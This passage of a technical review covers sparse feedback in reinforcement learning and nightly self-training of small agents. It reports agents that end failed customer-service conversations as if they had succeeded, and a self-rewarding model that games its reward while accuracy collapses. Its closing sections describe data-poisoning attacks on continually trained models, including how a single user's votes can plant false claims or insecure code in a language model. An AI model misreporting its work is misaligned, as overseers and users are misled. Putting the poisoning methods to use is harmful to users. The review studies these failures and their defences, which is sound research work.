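| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Same, with the division but without all-failure groups | 39.6% |

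Making the prediction reward ten times smaller did not help, because the division cancelled the change. Removing the division after the collapse did not help either, even though training continued. An operator would have had to act earlier. A warning rule based on the agents' behaviour detected three later collapses 13, 53 and 73 steps in advance.

Most of these results come from single runs, but the differences are large and the algebra explains them. The results also show that training can do damage while the main reward stays constant, if a minor reward still varies.

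### Dropping the division or resampling

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A lone success in 16 attempts then has an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths questions and tested it on five benchmarks. It reasoned about as well as with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

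In Wang's runs, dropping only the division, without any prediction reward, gave a success rate of 57.9% on a final test of 140 tasks, compared with an average of 44.1% over three runs of ordinary GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends Dr. GRPO, arguing that the division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder". The division does enlarge individual advantages in those groups, but the group's whole update is still weaker than an evenly split group's, as the first table shows.

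Dropping the division can also fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the required format 76% of the time with GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.

*TRiMS* still divides by a standard deviation, but calculates it over the whole batch. This works if outcomes vary elsewhere in the batch. In a batch of 16 groups where about half of all attempts succeed, a lone success in one group would have an advantage of about 1.9. But if it were the only success in the whole batch, its advantage would be 15, so this method is a poor choice when the first success comes after a long run of failures. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the divisor and reports fewer sudden jumps in the gradient.

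*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes dynamic sampling, which discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail and tries more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. The model had 32 billion weights and was trained on batches of 512 prompts, with 16 attempts at each. Adding dynamic sampling to the paper's other improvements raised the model's score on a 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling was added last, so the gain might have been different without the other improvements.

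Resampling until each group contains both a success and a failure gives every update a gradient, which prevents the long run of zero gradients that shrinks Adam's second moment. The number of attempts needed rises steeply as successes become rarer. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is about 10 at a success rate of 10% and 100 at 1%. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), where models learned to judge image quality, only 16% of groups gave no gradient. Resampling improved the results slightly but needed 87% more attempts and about 40% more time, and the developers went back to GRPO.

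### Why a rare success may deserve extra weight

A rare success is much more informative than a failure. If one attempt in 256 succeeds, a success carries 8 bits of information and a failure about 0.006. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones a model can learn the most from.

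Bay and Yearick simulated the effect with 6,000 prompts. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But each prompt had its own parameter, so a misleading update for one prompt could not damage the others as it could in a real network.

Yang gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does by dividing by the group mean instead of the standard deviation, so a single success in 16 attempts gets an advantage of 15. This makes the update follow the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. In early, uncontrolled comparisons, Yang saw no large or consistent difference in final performance between the two methods.

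Whether the extra weight is wise depends mainly on how reliable the reward is. Suppose one attempt in 256 succeeds, and the checker accepts every success but also 1% of failures. About 72% of the attempts it accepts are then failures. Extra weight is reasonable for a maths answer that a program can check exactly, but much riskier for a "thanks" that a judge may have misread.

### When users see only one answer

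GRPO cannot work directly on ordinary conversations, because a user usually sees one answer to each question. A group of one has no variation, so its advantage is always zero. Bay and Yearick point out that GRPO's repeated attempts take place during training, not while a user chats with the model.

A trainer can compare answers to different questions instead. If the student approves 15 answers and rejects one, dividing by the batch's standard deviation again gives the rejected answer an advantage of −3.87. But GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, whereas these scores also depend on the difficulty of each question and the user's mood, so the rejected answer may have been the best possible one to an impossible question.

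Resampling isn't practical either. If 10% of ratings are negative and users rate 0.6% of turns, as in the Google study, collecting one positive and one negative rating takes about 1,700 turns. The two ratings would almost certainly be for different questions.

An operator could create a group afterwards by having the model write 15 more answers to the student's question and a judge model score them. The comparison is then fair, but 15 of the 16 scores come from the judge. If the judge gives all the answers similarly low scores, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences between the scores into full-sized advantages, as it did with Wang's prediction reward.

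A fixed scale may be the simplest safeguard when feedback is only ever −1, 0 or +1. Normalisation helps when the size of rewards is unknown or changes, but here it is known in advance. Subtracting the batch average would give the student's one rejection among 15 approvals an advantage of −1.9, however long the preceding quiet stretch had lasted.

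## A small model trained every night on its users' reactions

Kongsilp's study, published in November 2026, simulated 127 deployments of a small language model. Most lasted 14 to 60 days, and the longest lasted a year. The model was trained each night on attempts that appeared successful. This method needs no reward scale, but a single example can still dominate an update if there are few others that night.

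### The nightly cycle

The agent ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, which are small enough for a phone or laptop. Kongsilp froze those weights and trained only a LoRA adapter. Each day, the agent attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted to every attempt, and a judge decided which attempts would become lessons. At night, the trainer ran 10 to 40 steps of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. The new adapter went into service the next morning. A regular exam on unseen tasks measured progress, but no adapter had to pass it before release.

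Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searches, clicks and buys. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps, and the shop scores how well the product matches the request. Each step of a lesson becomes one training example, and the trainer uses four examples per update. It also replays examples from old lessons, keeping only the latest 150.

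The other runs used τ²-bench, where the agent serves airline, retail and telecom customers. A program checks the final state of the company's database to decide whether the agent did what it should. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customers.

For WebShop, Kongsilp designed two kinds of user. The plain user stayed silent after a fifth of attempts and responded to the rest with a fixed kind of sentence that matched the outcome. The realistic user was less predictable. If the agent bought nothing, this user gave up about half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time, and otherwise said nothing. A randomly chosen personality, such as polite or blunt, shifted these odds, and Gemini wrote the messages.

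The experiments compared four kinds of judge:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt |
|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user chose to give, which a fixed rule identifies without error |
| The agent itself | Its own steps and purchase, plus the user's comment in some runs |
| Separate reader | The user's request, next move and words, but nothing about what the agent did |

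The separate reader was another model with 0.6 billion weights, trained to interpret reactions before the runs and frozen during them. It scored each reaction 100, 80, 20 or 0, or marked it unclear. The agent learned from attempts whose reactions scored 100 or 80, with the 80s counting half as much.

### Two weeks in the shop

On WebShop's scale of 0 to 100, the untrained agent scored about 13. These are the averages after 14 days with the plain user, over five runs per judge (four for the agent judging itself without comments):

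| Judge | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 |
| Stated verdict | 42 |
| The agent itself | 27 |
| The agent itself, with the user's comment | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

With true outcomes, the agent reached 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run lasted a year and ended at 61. When the agent judged itself, it reached 55 in the first week and lost more than half of that in the second. Five agents that also saw the user's comments trained for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end.

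With the plain user, the first version of the separate reader led to an average of 40 on day 14. With realistic users, two of the second version's five runs reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three runs, the reader had accepted one to three attempts that ended with the user politely giving up. In one case, the agent had bought nothing for the user, who wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader scored this reaction 100, with 92% confidence.

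In these runs, "collapse" mostly meant that agents stopped completing purchases. The untrained agent bought something on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Training had therefore taught it to complete a purchase. The 12 collapsed agents bought something on 4%. A skill that depends on pressing one button may be unusually easy to gain and lose, so subtler skills might respond more slowly.

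### Why one mistake weighs so much

On the first night, the runs with a separate reader had between 0 and 6 lessons, so one failed attempt could make up a large part of the training data. In the first three experiments, every step counted equally, which gave failures more weight because an attempt without a purchase used all 15 steps, while a successful purchase took about 3. The table shows how much of a night's training one such failure would account for.

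| Other lessons that night (3 steps each) | Failure's share if every step counts equally | Failure's share if every lesson counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% |
| 19 | 21% | 5% |

Training on a 15-step failure also teaches the agent to keep browsing, because all 15 examples show it searching or clicking on something other than the button that completes the purchase.

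Having few lessons does not make the update small, because the trainer takes at least 10 training steps, which use 40 examples. If a night's only lesson has three steps, each of those will be used about 13 times.

Replay then keeps the mistake in the training data. The 150 stored examples correspond to about 40 to 50 lessons. With true outcomes as the judge, the agent gained about 20 lessons a day, so a lesson dropped out after two or three nights. At two lessons a day, it would stay for more than 20 nights. On τ²-bench, the store had room for 150 whole conversations. The runs with a reader collected fewer than 80 on average in 30 days, so typically none dropped out.

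A collapsed agent also produces data that keeps it collapsed. It buys nothing, many users politely give up, and the reader occasionally misclassifies one of their reactions as approval. In the three runs that collapsed under the second reader, 96% to 100% of lessons were failures.

Kongsilp tried counting each lesson once and training only after five new lessons had arrived, but two of five runs still ended at 0 to 3. The minimum batch size gave limited protection, perhaps because several lessons in a batch can be wrong.

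The best evidence that early mistakes matter comes from the 20 WebShop runs with a separate reader. In seven of them, the agent learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those runs ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, one ended at 6 because its agent never learned anything, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. All these agents started at about the same level, so an earlier collapse cannot explain the difference. But Kongsilp did not assign the failures at random, and the runs also differed in reader version and user type.

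A second piece of evidence is that, across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This evidence is weaker than it looks because it is partly circular, since an agent that has collapsed can produce only failures. The correlation also shrinks to −0.61 without the runs with true outcomes, which all had perfect lessons and high scores.

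A shrunken second moment in Adam cannot explain the collapses on the first night, since no earlier updates had occurred to shrink it. Adam could still have contributed, because its step size depends little on the size of the gradient. One lesson may therefore move the weights almost as far as 20 would in the same number of steps. For the same reason, giving half weight to lessons that scored 80 would make little difference on a night when every lesson had that score. The study did not compare optimizers or measure the size of the updates, so it cannot separate these effects from the effect of what the lessons taught.

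The morning exam could have prevented much of the damage if it had been used as a release gate. An agent that drops from 13 to 0 overnight would fail even a crude gate, and the operator could then roll back to the previous adapter. The operator would also have to delete the bad lesson, or the next night's replay would include it again. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for improving small models in production, retrains from the original model each time, so it doesn't build on earlier damage, and going back to an earlier dataset restores the earlier behaviour.

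An operator could also look for examples that would change the model too much before training on them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters and its loss on test data would change if one training example counted more. Researchers have applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the results are approximations, and the operator still needs good test data.

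### What abstaining achieved

The third version of the reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the verdict only if it is clear. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and reluctant acceptance do not count as clear verdicts, so the agent learns nothing from them. The reader also abstains when its confidence in either the check or the score is too low.

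Kongsilp tested the second and third versions on 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs. In the third version, the reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8% in the second. It also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", down from 70%. The test favours the third version because that version's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the message from the user who wanted loafers.

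Even an error rate of 1% can matter when failures are common. If the untrained agent bought nothing on 81% of its 30 daily tasks, as in the exam, about 12 users a day would give up. The second reader would then accept about two of these failures every night, and the third about one every eight nights. Once the agent has learned to buy, users rarely give up and the risk falls, so the strictest reading is most useful in the first few days.

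Four of the five agents with the third reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for true outcomes. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0. With so few runs, the evidence for a gap between the two judges depends on the statistical test used. The difference is not reliable in a test based on averages (p = 0.19), but it is in one based on ranks (p = 0.01).

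Kongsilp then extended the runs to 60 days. The four successful agents' scores fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. They gained about two lessons a day and learned from only 10% to 13% of their own good attempts, because users seldom gave a clear verdict. Agents that learned from true outcomes still scored 62.

The cause of this fade is unknown. Agents with the first reader held their gains for two weeks with at most seven lessons in total, which is evidence against the small number of lessons as the cause. Repetition may be the cause, since agents with the third reader would have trained on each lesson roughly ten times as often as those with true outcomes, which might have fitted them too closely to a few old purchases. Kongsilp proposes limiting an agent that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day. If its gains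 also faded, errors by the reader could not be the main cause.

Adam's second moment seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The trainer can take at most 2,400 steps in sixty nights. With Adam's default settings, even if the trainer kept the averages overnight and every previous gradient were zero, the next isolated gradient would produce a first step only about three times the normal size.

The gradual decline would also be harder for a release gate to catch than a sudden collapse. The four agents lost less than one point a day on average, so a gate that compared each new version with the previous day's might never flag the decline, but one that compared it with the best version so far would.

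Abstaining has been useful in other evaluations. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested language models that help developers choose which customer-service agent to release. When two agents were almost equally good, the main judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Declining to choose when the scores were too close reduced the error rate to 15% on the remaining pairs. A developer can use a more expensive test for the undecided pairs. An assistant that learns from one user usually can't, so every abstention leaves it with less to learn from.

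### Why self-judged training decayed

When the agent judged its own work, between 17% and 47% of the lessons were failures. This is a plausible reason for the decay, but the share of failures did not clearly differ between good and bad runs within this group. The comparison with true outcomes is also imperfect. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected a WebShop attempt, the agent got a second try, and the trainer taught it to prefer a successful retry over the first attempt. Agents that learned from true outcomes had no retries, so these extra examples might have contributed to the decay.

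Such a decline can occur even with an accurate judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-weight model on programming tasks graded by a program. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. In a longer series of short training rounds, saving the best version from each round and stopping the next round soon after its expected peak raised the final success rate from 12% to 22%. Kongsilp's agents may have avoided this decline because they learned by imitating a steady supply of new successes.

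A judge that changes along with the agent carries an additional risk. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The reward eventually jumped while accuracy collapsed, because a model can earn a perfect reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model learned to solve integrals from the judgements of a frozen copy of itself. It reached 43% on a test from a university integration contest and then levelled off. Freezing the judge may have helped prevent a collapse, though the two studies also differed in their tasks and length of training.

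### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop users always knew whether the agent had bought the right product. But a τ²-bench customer sees only the conversation, so the agent can say it has cancelled a flight when the booking is still in the database.

Much larger models also act as if they have succeeded when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench conversations from eight model families. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent ended the conversation as if it had succeeded, compared with only 3% of the telecom failures. Telecom customers operate their own phones during the conversation, which probably makes a false claim of success harder to sustain.

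Kongsilp ran agents of both sizes on τ²-bench for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of size and judge. The third reader accepted 444 conversations in total, of which 80% were failures. It had interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, since they were sincerely thanking the agent for work it had not done.

Thanks could even be a sign of failure. Before any training, the reader accepted 30% of failed airline conversations but only 6% of successful ones. This is likely because the agent should refuse some airline requests, and few customers thank an agent for a refusal.

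The agents practised airline and retail tasks but not telecom. The table shows the average share of exam tasks they completed on day 0 and day 30.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7 billion weights, reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6 billion weights, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
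| 0.6 billion weights, reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

Across all exam tasks, the larger agent's score fell from 23% to 4% with the reader and from 23% to 13% with true outcomes. The difference between the final scores is not statistically significant. The difference is clearer in the airline results, where all three runs with true outcomes ended at 35% and the three with the reader ended at 0%, 0% and 6%.

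Wrong lessons cannot explain the overall decline with true outcomes, since every lesson was a success. About three-quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, and Kongsilp suspects this imbalance narrowed the agent's skills. But the study had no untrained comparison on τ²-bench, and the drop in retail is small enough to be noise.

The airline and retail scores should be read with some caution, because Kongsilp's smaller model may have had almost no skill to lose in these domains. Both before and after training, it scored about the same as an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks in the original τ-bench, because some tasks require no change to the database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that an empty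 attempt passes 5 of 115 retail tasks.

That would also explain why the smaller model did not collapse there. Kongsilp attributes this to the smaller model learning from few conversations, but it learned from 212 over its three runs with the reader, nearly as many as the 232 the larger model learned from. The larger model's improvement to 35% with true outcomes may also partly reflect learning to leave the database alone.

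### Would real users be as misleading?

All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and simulated users tend to be too polite. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the original τ-bench. They were polite in 15% of turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o in the same role. Real users might therefore send fewer warm messages after a failure they can see.

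But people also miss failures they cannot see. Zhou and colleagues found that when the benchmark scored a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 71% of the time. The benchmark may be wrong in some of these cases, since it accepts only one final database state even if another would satisfy the customer. For the same reason, a real customer might have found some of the failures among Kongsilp's τ²-bench lessons acceptable.

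Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 τ²-bench transcripts. The agent had failed in 23 (57.5%) of the 40 conversations that satisfied the raters and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction did not predict success. A language model judge that could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database predicted success much better. In a larger set of conversations, the agent had failed in 20% of those this judge accepted, compared with 40% overall.

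Giving users a chance to check the result helps for the same reason. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users judged 56% of failed computer tasks to be complete when the agent delivered them, but only 27% after checking the website. An operator could therefore ask for feedback after the user has seen the new booking, or learn from later actions such as the return of a pair of shoes, which is informative even if the customer was polite at the time. But such evidence arrives late, and it is incomplete because some customers keep shoes that don't fit.

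Training on real conversations can help, but the benefits are uneven. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using what users said in their follow-up messages improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### Keeping lessons in a written memory

An agent can also learn without changing its weights by writing down lessons and looking them up later. In July 2026, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this in *Learning on the Job* with Spark, a memory system made by their employer. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule that described a situation and what to do in it. Before acting in later conversations, it could search the memory for relevant rules.

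The test used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, and the agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds. All versions of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. One version received only a success or failure result for each attempt, and after a failure it could write down only what to avoid. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

| Model and feedback | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
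|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, with corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Its success rate also rose, to 28.9%, when it used the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had stored in memory from the same tasks.

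Mistral Large solved more tasks when it learned with corrections than when it learned only from success or failure, but it was less consistent on them. After solving a task, it solved it again in the next round 65% of the time with corrections and 88% of the time without them.

These results are hard to compare with Kongsilp's, because Tablan and colleagues measured improvement on repeated tasks, whereas the WebShop agents were tested on tasks they had never practised. In Tablan and colleagues' first round, agents with a memory did about as well as those without one, even though the memory already held rules from earlier tasks, so the rules helped little with new problems. Tablan and colleagues also ran each version only once, and the feedback was always correct.

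A written memory limits the damage from one bad lesson. A wrong rule affects the agent only when the agent retrieves it, whereas a bad night of training changes weights that the agent uses for every task. An operator can read and delete the rule. A written memory also has no optimizer state that could change during a period with little feedback.

Unreliable feedback could still do lasting harm. After a success, the system labels the new rule as verified and instructs the agent never to contradict or weaken it. If a customer's "thanks" counted as success, a wrong rule would receive the same protection, and a user could exploit this by lying. Tablan and colleagues relied on other parts of Spark, which rank rules by trustworthiness, to handle such errors, but did not test how well this works.

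The approach may also work less well for small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gave six small models a record of a failed action and its error message. All six became more likely to repeat the action. They reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before they had seen the failure, mainly because they could copy its text from the record. A rule might avoid this problem if it states the correct action instead of quoting the wrong one as a warning.

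The two approaches can be combined. Dong and colleagues had models write down lessons from text-based games, then trained them to act as if they had the notes even when they didn't. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, the same size as Kongsilp's larger agent, improved over successive rounds. However, its feedback was plentiful and accurate. Each round of training used at least 1,280 games, and the game's responses always showed correctly whether a move had worked.

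## Poisoning a model that learns from a live stream

Kongsilp's simulated users misled the agent by being polite. Other users may mislead a model deliberately, by supplying data or feedback meant to make it worse or to plant a behaviour. This is known as data poisoning. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset must prepare every bad example before training starts, and the trainer shuffles them in with the rest. With continual updating, examples reach the trainer in the order people produce them. The attacker can choose when to act, watch how the model responds and adjust the next example.

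### What an attacker gains from order

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied simple classifiers that made one small update after each of 400 examples. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples. Attacks that exploited the order of the examples generally did more damage than attacks designed for a shuffled dataset.

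The best time to attack depended on the attacker's goal and on the learning rate. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, an attacker who cared only about the final model did best by striking near the end of the stream, where few clean examples remained to undo the damage. An attacker who wanted errors throughout the period usually did better by striking early. When the learning rate fell quickly, striking early was best for both goals, because the first step's learning rate was 400 times the last one's and the model depended heavily on its first few examples.

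A real attacker can't see future data. The attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) had only the current model, its update rule and the data so far. In one simulation, the model estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers, which were at −1 and +1, and the attacker tried to move the estimates to −3 and +3. It tried to minimise a combination of the model's distance from this target and the size of the changes to the data.

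| Attacker's strategy | Total cost over 500 steps (lower is better for the attacker) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Choosing what looks best for the current step | 3,372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knowing all future data | 1,256 |

The attacker that planned ahead achieved over 99% of the reduction possible with perfect knowledge, while the step-by-step attacker achieved about 11%. The planner made large changes at first to move the model quickly, then small ones to hold it in place. An operator who missed the first phase might therefore see little wrong with the data afterwards. The results were similar on ten real datasets, except where limited computing time let the planner look only 20 steps ahead.

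Researchers usually measure a poisoning attack by the number of poisoned examples, but that number means little if the attacker can easily produce more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead proposes two measures based on time. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker is active from 1 to 10 March and the operator collects data until 31 March, the earliness is 31 days and the duration is 10 days. Both measures require timestamps that the attacker can't forge, which is a reasonable assumption if the operator's own server records them.

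### A thousand harmless-looking updates, then one batch

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, showed that an attacker can make a single update much more damaging by preparing the model first. They trained an image classifier for 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In a direct attack, one poisoned batch cut the classifier's accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. In the other attack, 1,000 malicious preparatory updates left accuracy at 82.1%, and one clean batch then cut it to 27.7%.

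In a related test, longer preparation did more damage. Accuracy after the clean batch was 84.1% with 50 preparatory updates, 63.0% with 200 and 41.7% with 500.

A first-order approximation explains why a clean batch can do this. One step of gradient descent changes the loss on test images by about

−β · (g_test · g_batch)

Here β is the learning rate, g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test images, and g_batch is the gradient on the new batch. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and summing the results. In a normally trained model, a change that helps with one batch of images usually helps with others too, so the sum is usually positive and the test loss falls.

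The preparatory updates move the weights to values that make this sum strongly negative. The next step still improves the model on the new batch but makes it worse on nearly everything else. With a learning rate of 0.1, a sum of 1 would lower the test loss by 0.1, while a sum of −20 would raise it by 2. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it explains the direction of the change better than its exact size.

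Accuracy monitoring did not reveal the preparation because accuracy depends on the current weights, while the attack changed what the next update would do. Each preparatory update combined the ordinary gradient, which kept accuracy up, with a change that made the model more sensitive to the next update. The visible damage then came in a single step, so monitoring could not prevent it.

The 1,000 updates were quiet only in that accuracy barely moved. Fully labeled batches kept arriving, and the optimizer was gradient descent with momentum, which has no second-moment estimate to shrink. A closer parallel is bursting in adaptive controllers, although the drift there usually comes from noise rather than an attacker steering it.

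Gradient clipping helped much less against the prepared attack than against a direct one:

| Limit on the gradient's norm | Accuracy after a direct attack | Accuracy after preparation and a clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Clipping shrinks the unusually large gradient that the direct attack relied on, but a prepared model can collapse after a gradient of ordinary size. The tightest clipping limit nearly removed the effect in this comparison, but it also slowed normal learning, and a more aggressive preparation still lowered accuracy to 76.6%.

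Few attackers would have the access these results require, and an ordinary user of a commercial assistant has none of it. The collapse to 27.7% comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates. The attacker could see the weights at every step, knew in advance which batch would come last, and could alter the updates devices submitted.

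When the attacker could alter only the training images, the largest drop in one step was about 12 points. It was about 6 points when the attacker altered a tenth of the images in each batch. Some of the larger drops also involved raising the optimizer's momentum setting, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

A release gate that tested every version would catch a 54-point drop before users saw it. But rolling back one step would not be enough, because the restored weights would be just as sensitive. The operator would have to go back to a version from before the preparation began, and the accuracy record would give little indication of when that was.

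### Comparing old and new versions of the model

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) look for poisoned images by measuring how far the current model's predictions on each incoming image diverge from those of an older version. The attacker designs each poisoned image to exploit the current weights, so the older version tends to respond to it differently.

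The current model's predictions also diverge from the older version's on clean images, because the model has kept learning, but they usually diverge more on poisoned ones. In one network, the average divergence from a version saved four passes through the data earlier was 0.43 for clean images and 0.73 for poisoned ones. For a version saved 28 passes earlier, the figures were 0.73 and 4.02. In another type of network, poisoned images didn't clearly stand out until the saved version was 28 passes old, so an operator would have to find a suitable age by experiment.

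The defence slightly changes each suspicious image so that the model finds it easier to classify, and stops when the divergence falls below a threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a model that started at 86.3% accuracy:

| Defence | Accuracy after preparation | Accuracy after the final batch | Accuracy after training on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
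| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Correcting every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The new defence limited the final drop to 3.8 points, compared with 25.3 without a defence and 4.6 with gradient clipping. Its advantage over clipping is modest, since it ended 2.2 points higher under attack but 1.5 points lower when all the data was clean.

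This attack was also much less stealthy than the one that took 1,000 updates. The undefended model had already lost more than 10 points of accuracy before the final batch, which came after only one to three preparatory batches. An ordinary accuracy monitor might have detected that drop.

An attacker who knows about the comparison could design images on which both versions give similar predictions, but this restricts the attack. As Zhu and colleagues tightened the restriction on an undefended model, the drop from the final batch shrank from 30 points to about 5.

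The method might work poorly if every advantage has been zero for weeks, although these experiments did not test that. The old and current versions would then be nearly identical, so they would also agree on poisoned examples. An operator would do better to choose the saved version by how much the weights have changed since it was saved than by its date.

### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) considers an attacker with far less access. The attacker is one ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but can't write the answers. This user can get the model to produce a false claim some of the time, then vote for the answers that contain it. Training on these votes can make the claim more common in other conversations.

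Most of their experiments used Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion weights, and simulated logs of 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They trained the model with KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes.

They first measured an upper bound by inserting the attacker's examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. With only prompts and votes, the results were weaker and less consistent:

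| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented creatures | 51% to 65% | Little change |
| False financial news | 81% | Little change |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model chose the invented facts 5% of the time before training and 51% after, so the votes clearly changed its answers. But each question had two options, so 51% could mean that the model was choosing almost at random, not that it had learned the claims. The open-ended results support this more cautious reading, since only 16% of those answers contained the planted content even in a test where the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 ratings.

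Insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions without as many votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a fact that contradicts its knowledge. If so, attackers may find it more practical to instil bad habits than false beliefs.

Ordinary feedback only partly diluted the attack. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no planted examples. The number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data, probably because the attacker's votes all pushed in the same direction, while the ordinary feedback was about other subjects and did little to counteract them.

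This makes subjects with sparse feedback especially vulnerable. Many users might correct a false claim about the stock market, but perhaps nobody except the attacker would ask about an obscure software library. Attackers can also vote far more often than other people. In the Google study, 100 votes from one attacker would have been about half as many as all the developers' ratings combined.

The attack may depend on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended answers. They consider this comparable to the KTO results, but it looks much smaller. They didn't train a commercial system or test any defences, so companies' safeguards might stop the attack. GPT-5 produced the planted content in 43% of trials when prompted to, which shows only that the first stage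 can work on a stronger model.

### Could an attacker wait for a quiet stretch?

None of these studies tests an attack timed to a period when the optimizer receives little gradient signal. The possibility of such an attack is an inference from separate results.

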